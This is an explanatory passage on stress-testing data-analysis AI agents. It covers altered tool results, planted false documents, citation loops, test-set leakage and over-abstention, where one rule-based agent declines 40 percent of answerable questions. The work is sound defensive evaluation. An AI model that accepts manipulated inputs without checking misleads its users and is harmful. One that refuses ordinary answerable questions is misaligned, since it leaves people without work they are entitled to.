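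Memory can also hide damage on answer-preserving items, so the test needs some items with a new answer as well.

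## Repairing the agent and testing it again

Once a tester has traced failures to a cause, such as subtotal rows or near-duplicate names, the developer can try to repair the agent. Repairs range in effort from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model.

### Warnings and data profiles

Prompts that warned the agent what might be wrong with the data helped models handle damaged but repairable tables. On TrustDABench's unanswerable items, scores stayed low even with a warning. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models gained the most on these items, but they publish no figures for this, so the size of the gain is unknown.

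They would prefer models that check the evidence at every step without being told to, because a prompt can only list the faults that somebody thought of. A prompt that mentions subtotals gives away the trap in a test item about subtotals and may not help when two columns have the same header. The tester should therefore also try the prompt on faults it doesn't mention.

Before the agent starts, a program can summarize the files in a data profile. The profile can list the sheets, the number of blanks in each column, and every distinct value in columns that have only a few. For the altered sales tables, it would show the blank amount, the word "subtotal" in the `row_type` column, and the two spellings under id 114. There seems to be little published evidence on how much this helps. It should help an agent that reads only the first five rows, but it may not help one that finds a problem and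 continues anyway, as GPT-5.5 did with its two "Total Score" columns.

### Checking results against the table

An agent can also check a result against the rows it came from. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests whether agents do this when a tool returns a wrong value. A program between the agent and its tools ran each tool correctly, then altered the result before the agent saw it, leaving the source table intact. In one example, store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result gives that amount to store A. Other alterations multiplied a total, swapped the treatment and control groups, or supplied an outdated description of a column. None of the alterations caused an error message, and the agent could still inspect the original rows. The single-table tasks had at most 12 rows.

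With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the success rate on 118 tasks fell from 92–99 percent to 59–67 percent. Depending on the framework, the agent gave the wrong answer without checking or noticing a problem in 27 to 53 percent of runs where an altered result reached it. This rate also varied by model, averaging 62 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and 20 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a smaller set of numerical tasks.

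Tao and Yin then compared three repairs, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each adds a second attempt and always uses its answer. The figures for unaltered results combine their scores for two groups of tasks:

| Method | Right, results unaltered | Right, one result altered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 99% | 100% | 36 seconds |
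| Second attempt, told to verify the first answer | 92% | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist | 98% | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist includes units, filters, column meanings, and whether each value belongs to the right name. It did no better than a plain retry, but the test favored retrying because the program altered only one result per task, so whatever the agent looked up afterwards was correct.

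Verification without the checklist probably did better than its score in the table suggests. Two people marked 200 of the answers and found that the automatic marker had wrongly failed eight, six of them from this method. On the 20 tasks in that sample, verification with an altered result scored 80 percent from the automatic marker and 100 percent from the people, the same as a plain retry.

Checking helped much less when the program could alter later results as well. Across 1,572 runs of this kind, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent checked and still gave the altered answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned altered data. In a separate experiment on three public datasets, agents began with an altered result. When the fresh data were correct, agents that started over were right in 48 of 48 attempts, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. When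 the fresh data were also altered, neither group got any answers right.

A check therefore needs evidence that doesn't share the original fault. This limits how much checking helps with most of the items described so far, because their traps are in the table itself. An agent that has added Northgate's subtotal row to its total will find the same row when it looks again. It has to recognise the row as a subtotal, and another copy of the same numbers won't help it do that.

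The agent could also abstain whenever two attempts disagree, but this can leave many tasks without a correct answer. On 20 numerical tasks, a version that did so was right only 65 percent of the time when nobody had altered anything, and 35 percent of the time when the program was altering results.

In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) make answers easier for a person to check. Their agent can attach a basic factual statement only to a value that its code has computed, and the system records which data went into that value. About 88 percent of the claims in its answers had support in this record, compared with 79 percent for the best other agent they tested. As they acknowledge, the record shows where a number came from but doesn't guarantee that the description is right. If the agent wrongly labels 160,000 as "total sales to Northgate", the record still traces the number to four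 real cells, one of which is the subtotal.

### Fixed rules outside the model

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, went further and took most decisions away from the model. The resulting agent, QueryProof, combines a 7-billion-parameter model with a catalogue of the database's columns and a file of official business definitions. If the file defines two kinds of revenue and a user asks only for "revenue", a rule makes the agent ask which kind they mean. Other rules make it abstain if the database doesn't cover the requested period or lacks the requested quantity. The model suggests which definition fits a phrase and writes the SQL. After the query runs, a program checks that it applied the required filters and dates and that the result isn't empty or impossible.

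These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 8 of the 24 answers that passed them on the validation questions were wrong.

Lee wrote 400 questions about two invented companies' databases. Only 184 have an answer. The others call for a clarification, an abstention, or a refusal to do something forbidden, such as changing the data. The main score, the Business Truth Rate, is

BTR = (1/n) Σ_t ok(t),

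where n is the number of questions and ok(t) is 1 if the agent responds to question t in the required way, and 0 otherwise. If the question has an answer, the result must also be correct. A correct abstention therefore earns as much as a correct total.

On the 80 test questions, QueryProof scored 53.7 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, prompted directly, scored 30.0 percent. Their responses break down as follows:

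| Response | QueryProof | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 16 |
| Correct clarification, abstention or refusal | 19 | 8 |
| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answer to an ambiguous or unanswerable question | 13 | 29 |
| SQL that failed to run | 0 | 16 |
| Abstention or clarification on an answerable question | 16 | 4 |
| Other failure to respond as required | 8 | 3 |

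QueryProof made far fewer errors, but its over-abstention rate was 40 percent (16 of 40 answerable questions), against 10 percent for the larger model.

The 32B model had neither the definitions nor the checks that QueryProof had, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model with rules beats a large one. Lee acknowledges this and says the missing experiment is to give the larger model the same rules. Both systems got half of the 32 ordinary questions right. Lee attributes the whole gap to questions where the right response isn't an answer, but 8 of QueryProof's 19 extra successes were correct answers to questions affected by a renamed or retired column. QueryProof had a list of retired columns and the larger model didn't, so this part of the gap may just reflect better information.

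The size of the gain is also uncertain. If the 80 questions are independent, the 95 percent interval for the 24-point difference is 11 to 37.5 points. But the questions come from only ten template families, and resampling whole families gives an interval of −12.5 to 56 points.

One of Lee's additions made the agent abstain or call a larger model when its confidence was low. This raised the score on the validation questions from 72.5 to 73.8 percent but lowered it on the test questions from 56.2 to 53.7 percent. The addition eliminated the agent's two wrong numbers on answerable questions but increased over-abstentions from 12 to 16.

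Lee had also planned to retrain the model if development produced at least 100 verified examples of recurring errors that prompting and retrieval hadn't solved. Lee found 12 at first, and 20 after fixing bugs in the rules, so didn't retrain it. Developers who have enough altered examples could still train on them, as Zhao and colleagues tried with ROBUT.

### Phrases that came from the test questions

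Before running the test, Lee relabelled 50 questions without looking at the original labels, and disagreed with four of them. While looking into the disagreements, Lee found five phrases in the agent's handwritten list of synonyms that could only have come from the test set. The phrases did not occur in the development questions, the validation questions or the file of definitions, but they matched all 16 ambiguous test questions. With these phrases, the agent would have recognised all 16 as ambiguous.

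Lee removed the phrases before any model saw the test questions, and confirmed that the list still gave identical output on all the development and validation questions. Lee also added an automatic check that fails if the list again contains a phrase found only in the test. Lee predicted in writing that the agent would do worse on the test than on validation, and it scored 20 points lower. But the 32B model, which nobody had changed, also scored 17.5 points lower, so the removal can't explain the agent's whole fall. QueryProof handled 4 of the 16 ambiguous questions correctly.

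Even after this, Lee declined to call the test set clean. The phrases proved that test content had reached the person building the agent, who may have used it when deciding which rules to write, and deleting five phrases doesn't undo those decisions. Lee therefore describes the result as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure" and calls the exposure the most serious threat to it.

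The same search found a fault that had hurt a competing system used as a baseline. Its prompt was supposed to include an example of an abstention, but the example existed only in the test set, so the software had silently left it out. Lee replaced it with an example from the development set and ran the baseline again.

Other testers can easily repeat this search with a program that lists the phrases in the agent's prompts and rules that match test items but appear nowhere in the development material. The program will miss cases where knowledge of the test items influenced the repair but their exact wording wasn't copied, so it is safer if the person who writes the repair never sees the test items.

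### What to hold out

Lee kept each family of templates in one part of the data, so that no test question was a paraphrase of a development question. Someone testing an agent on altered data should likewise keep a whole kind of change out of development. If a developer repairs an agent using subtotal rows, new test items with subtotal rows show only whether the repair works on subtotals, not whether the agent now notices other rows that aren't sales, such as a sample entry.

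Two operators with different names can be too similar to split between repair and retesting. TrustDABench has one operator that removes a necessary column and another that removes evidence a later step needs. In both published examples of the second operator, the constructor deleted a column. A developer who had practised on the first would already know what to expect from the second, so the two belong in the same set.

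Holding out whole families has a cost when there are only a few. In Lee's data, every family of questions that could mean either of two defined measures ended up in development or validation. The test therefore never exercised the agent's main rule for ambiguity. It is better to use four groups of items:

| Items | What they test |
|---|---|
| Those used to design the repair | Whether it does what the developer intended |
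| New items with the same kind of change | Whether it works beyond those examples |
| Items with kinds of change kept out of development | Whether it helps with unfamiliar faults |
| Clean items | Whether it breaks anything that worked |

All versions of a clean question should go in the same set, either development or test. The tester runs the old and new agents several times on each of the four groups and reports over-abstention alongside the gain in the main score. For Lee's two systems, the tester would report both the 24-point difference in the main score and the rise in over-abstention from 10 to 40 percent.

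### A rule that requires customer ids

Suppose an agent selects customers by exact name and reports 65,000 for Northgate Supply Ltd, because one of its rows is in capitals. The developer adds a rule that the agent must look up the customer's id, add up the rows with that id, and abstain if the table has no ids. These are the results on five versions of the sales table:

| Sales table | Right response | Before the rule | After the rule |
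|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Two Northgates, one row in capitals | 80,000 | 65,000 | 80,000 |
| Clean, but with the id column removed | 80,000 | 80,000 | Abstains |
| Two Northgates, one row with a blank id and the name "Northgate" | 65,000 or 80,000, with the reason | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Subtotal row under id 114 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The rule fixes the name error, and it would also stop an agent with loose name matching from adding the other Northgate's sales. But without ids, the agent now refuses a question that it used to answer correctly, and when a single id is blank, it leaves out the 15,000 without reporting it. The rule doesn't affect the subtotal error, which has nothing to do with names. A tester who ran only the first two versions would miss these failures and conclude that the rule had solved the problem.

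The developer could let the agent use names when the id column is missing, and make it mention any row with a blank id and a similar name. Both repairs seem sensible, but the developer has now seen what happens without ids. Removing them no longer counts as an unfamiliar kind of change to the table, so the next test needs a different kind.

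## What a test result says about performance in actual use

Suppose the repaired agent answers 100 new questions about customers with near-duplicate names and gets 30 wrong. A single wrong answer shows that the agent can mix up two customers, and the 30% error rate estimates how often it does so on questions built the same way. The error rate in the sales office next month also depends on how often people there ask about such customers and whether the real names are as confusing as the tester's.

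### From the test's mix of questions to the office's

Suppose the same agent gets 5 percent of ordinary questions wrong. Its overall error rate is then

(share of near-duplicate questions × 30%) + (share of ordinary questions × 5%).

If an agent gets 5 percent of ordinary questions wrong and 30 percent of questions involving near-duplicate names, a test with equal numbers of both gives an error rate of 17.5 percent. In an office where only 2 percent of questions involve near-duplicates, the error rate is 5.5 percent. The tester has a good reason to use equal numbers, since 200 questions drawn at random from the office would include about four near-duplicates, too few to measure that error rate reliably. But the 17.5 percent doesn't match the error rate in actual use, so it is better to publish the two rates separately.

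As with agents A and B, the mix of questions can also determine which agent scores better. An agent that gets 10 percent of the near-duplicates and 6 percent of the ordinary questions wrong would easily win this test, with 8 percent errors. In the office, however, it would do slightly worse than the first agent, with 6.1 percent errors against 5.5.

To estimate the 2 percent, the tester can count how many questions in a sample of the logs name a customer with a near-duplicate. If there are 4 in 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent. Across that range, the overall error rate only varies from 5.1 to 6.3 percent. The error rate on ordinary questions has a much larger effect. If the 5 percent comes from 5 errors in 100 questions, the true rate could be below 2 percent or as high as 11 percent. A tester who puts all the effort into hard items can therefore get a poor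 estimate of the agent's overall error rate.

The calculation also assumes that the office's near-duplicates are about as hard as the test's. If the tester found the items by searching for failures, 30 percent is probably too high.

### When nothing fails

Suppose the developer repairs the agent again, and it now passes 50 independent items with near-duplicate names. An agent with a true failure rate of p would pass all 50 with probability (1 − p)^50, which is 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent. The upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore about 6 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limit. If the 50 items reuse only five pairs of names, and the agent always treats a given pair the same way, they amount to five trials and the upper limit is 45 percent.

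Rare errors can account for most of the harm. In 1,000 office questions, the original agent would get about 49 ordinary questions and 6 near-duplicate questions wrong. Suppose an ordinary error costs 50 to fix, while merging two customers costs 5,000 because the wrong company gets a bill. The ordinary errors would then cost 2,450 and the merged customers 30,000, so near-duplicates would account for 92 percent of the cost despite being only 2 percent of the questions.

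### Does passing one kind of test predict passing another?

Results from TrustDABench give little support for using one kind of test in place of the others. GPT-5.5 ranked first at refusing but sixth on layout changes, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on layout changes and third at refusing. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only eight models, that is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. Shi and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.81, between the models' refusal rankings on the benchmark's two source collections. A model's rank seems to carry over to new tables better than to a new kind of test.

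In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether resistance to one attack predicts resistance to another, using agents that search academic papers instead of tables. One attack planted false passages among the search results. The other added fake papers that cite one another in a loop, so that an agent following the references keeps returning to the same papers. After more than 11,000 runs on five agents, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict failures under one attack and tried it on the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that resistance to one attack hardly predicts resistance to the other.

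Zhan and colleagues' own figures for whole agents show no sign of the reversed order they describe. The agents that were better at resisting false passages also tended to be better at avoiding loops, with a rank correlation of 0.8 among the original five and 0.5 among five newer ones. Five agents are too few to establish a relation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false passages best among the newer agents, giving a wrong verdict in 26.3 percent of the cases it answered, but it still entered 58 percent of the loops. The average rate of wrong verdicts was 58.4 percent for the older agents and 42.5 percent for the newer ones, while entry into loops averaged about 73 percent in both groups, if the older group excludes Llama-3-70B. These rates are better evidence than the agents' rankings that a good score on one attack, or progress on it, doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

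An agent may avoid a trap only because it never reached it. Llama-3-70B entered only 5.6 percent of the loops, apparently the best result, but it followed references properly only 8 times in 450 runs and entered a loop in 7 of those. Similarly, an agent that never opens a workbook's second sheet can't be misled by what is on it. Before counting a pass, the tester should check that the agent reached the part of the data containing the trap.

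### How quickly a test can age

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) introduced bluffbench, a test in which a model draws a chart and describes it. The scores don't measure how an agent handles subtotals or similar names in tables, but they show how quickly a result can go out of date.

For 11 of the items, Couch and Altman secretly altered well-known datasets. In a table of cars, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value, so the plot showed fuel efficiency rising with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel efficiency fell. Another 13 items used invented data with suggestive names. One had weekly study hours and exam scores, which were unrelated except for a cluster of very high scores between 20 and 25 hours. Each model tried every item three times. The models got around 10 percent of the altered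 datasets right, compared with 50 to 65 percent of the invented ones. They scored 67 to 85 percent on plots with neutral column names, so they could read the plots reasonably well when the names didn't suggest an answer.

In January 2026, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, still reported that leading models largely failed. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 more time to reason, a private notepad, or a second model to describe the plot first never took it much above 10 percent on the altered datasets. Newer models did much better without such help. Posit, the data-science software company behind the test, lists the record scores on those datasets:

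| Model | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

By June 2026 Posit considered the test near saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. Every score in the table matches a whole number out of 33 (11 datasets tried three times), so the last step is probably a difference of two answers. Almost all of Fable 5's failures came after a safety filter mistook the question for a biology request and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes similar switches on another test, where the evaluators compared models separately on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without a switch. A tester should log which model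 produced each answer, because a product may switch models in the same way.

Posit warns that some of the improvement could come from models having seen bluffbench in their training data. But when its researchers tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic conversations, it mostly failed to fool the models there too, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

Four weeks after the June results, Posit published a harder version, bluffbench2. The agent first does some routine work in R, a programming language for statistics, and then plots data with a subtle but realistic flaw. In one plot of body mass index against cholesterol, about 30 points lie exactly on a straight line because one study site's values are estimates. An agent earns a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it when the user asks what the plot shows. Claude Fable 5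 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the top score of 16 percent.

The score depends largely on how faint the designers make the flaw, so the drop from 73 to 16 percent doesn't mean that Fable 5 got worse. An earlier draft of the cholesterol plot had about 50 points on the line, and Opus 4.8 consistently noticed them. The designers then made the flaw fainter. Nobody can estimate performance in actual use from the 16 percent without knowing how faint such flaws usually are in real plots.

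Posit attributes the failures to limited vision in the models, because the models reliably mention more visible flaws. Their habit of sometimes drawing an unrequested fitted line over the points may also matter. Altman and Couch show in their *AI Newsletter* (2026) that Fable 5 noticed about a quarter of the flaws in plots without the line and none in plots with it. The models chose when to add the line, so the two groups of plots may have differed in other ways.

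A test can still be useful when the strongest models score near the maximum. Posit plans to keep using the original bluffbench to find the cheapest model that reads plots reliably, because most of its users can't afford to run the strongest model all day.

### Missing human scores

Posit writes that models lag behind human data scientists on bluffbench2, and that any data scientist would probably score near 100 percent on the original test, but it reports no human scores for either. The estimate for the original is plausible for a plot that slopes the wrong way, but much less certain for faint flaws. Correll, Li and colleagues showed people sets of 20 charts, where 19 showed ordinary random data and one had the same value repeated in a fifth of its sample. People picked out the flawed chart 85 percent of the time when the charts used faint overlapping dots, but only 35 percent of the time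 with smoothed curves. They also knew to look for an odd chart, while an analyst at work usually has no such warning.

TrustDABench's ten experts reviewed the items but didn't take the test, so their votes can't serve as human scores either. It is unknown how many analysts would have added up the two conflicting figures for range hoods, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. Where human scores exist, they can be based on little data. Epoch AI's page on *SimpleBench*, a test of common sense, gives a human baseline of 84 percent, based on nine people who answered some of the questions.

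A company can get a more useful baseline by giving some of its own analysts the same files, questions and tools, without warning them of a trap. If the analysts and the agent both get 30 percent of the questions about near-duplicate names wrong, the agent is no worse than current practice on those questions, and the customer list needs fixing whether or not the company uses the agent.

### Results on the newest models

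Shi and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. For Astra, the *AI4Fire* test of wildfire questions does compare original and reworded versions, but the questions were too easy to reveal much. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page has harder professional tasks. Surge AI is a data-labelling company, and these are its own tests:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Charts | Tax assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
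| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% | 71.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% | 66.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.1% | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 71.0% | 4.8% |

The newer models have clearly improved on the spreadsheet test. On that test, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were all tested in TrustDABench, score 16.9, 10.3 and 6.9 percent. But even the best score is well below 50 percent, and the models' ranking changes from one test to the next. Opus 5.5 scores higher than Astra on spreadsheets but lower on charts. Argon scores highest on both but lowest of the four models on tax.

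Surge AI doesn't describe matched clean and altered versions of these tasks. An agent could fail a spreadsheet task because of a misleading layout, a difficult calculation or a strict marking scheme, and the score alone doesn't show which. The figures therefore don't show whether Astra or Opus 5.5 would count a subtotal row as part of Northgate's sales.

### What artificial items can do that usage logs can't

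The usual complaint about adversarial items is that they are unrealistic. A tester plants one fault in an otherwise clean table, whereas real files tend to have several, and real conversations with an agent can run to hundreds of messages. Posit makes this complaint about its own first test, which had no long instructions and asked about the plot in the first message.

When testers build an item themselves, they know what changed. *DRNoise* (2026) illustrates this with documents instead of tables. It has 100 research questions, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March and also delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificate entries and delivery records. The altered version keeps all of those records and adds one ordinary-looking article that names the wrong supplier. Gemini 3.5 Flash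 fell from 96.3 to 26.0 percent, and the four models that did well on the clean version lost between 66 and 88 points. The article is the only difference between the two versions, so it must have caused the drop.

The size of the drop generalizes much less than its cause. *DRNoise* always includes an explicit statement of the false answer but never of the true one. A real archive would often contain a correct summary as well as the wrong one, so the agent might do better.

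Unlike an adversarial test, a usage log contains real questions in their real proportions, but it has no second copy of each file with the suspected fault removed. If an agent does badly on customers with near-duplicate names, the names may not be the reason, because those customers may also be large firms with many branches and complicated accounts. Logs also don't identify errors that users fail to notice, since a user who believes a wrong total has no reason to report it.

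The built items and the log together gave a predicted error rate of 5.5 percent in the office. Someone can check this prediction by working out the right answers to 200 randomly chosen office questions by hand. If the prediction is right, about 11 of the agent's answers should be wrong, though anything from 5 to 17 would be unsurprising. If 30 are wrong, the office's questions probably contain some difficulty that the test left out, and examining the wrong answers could help identify it.
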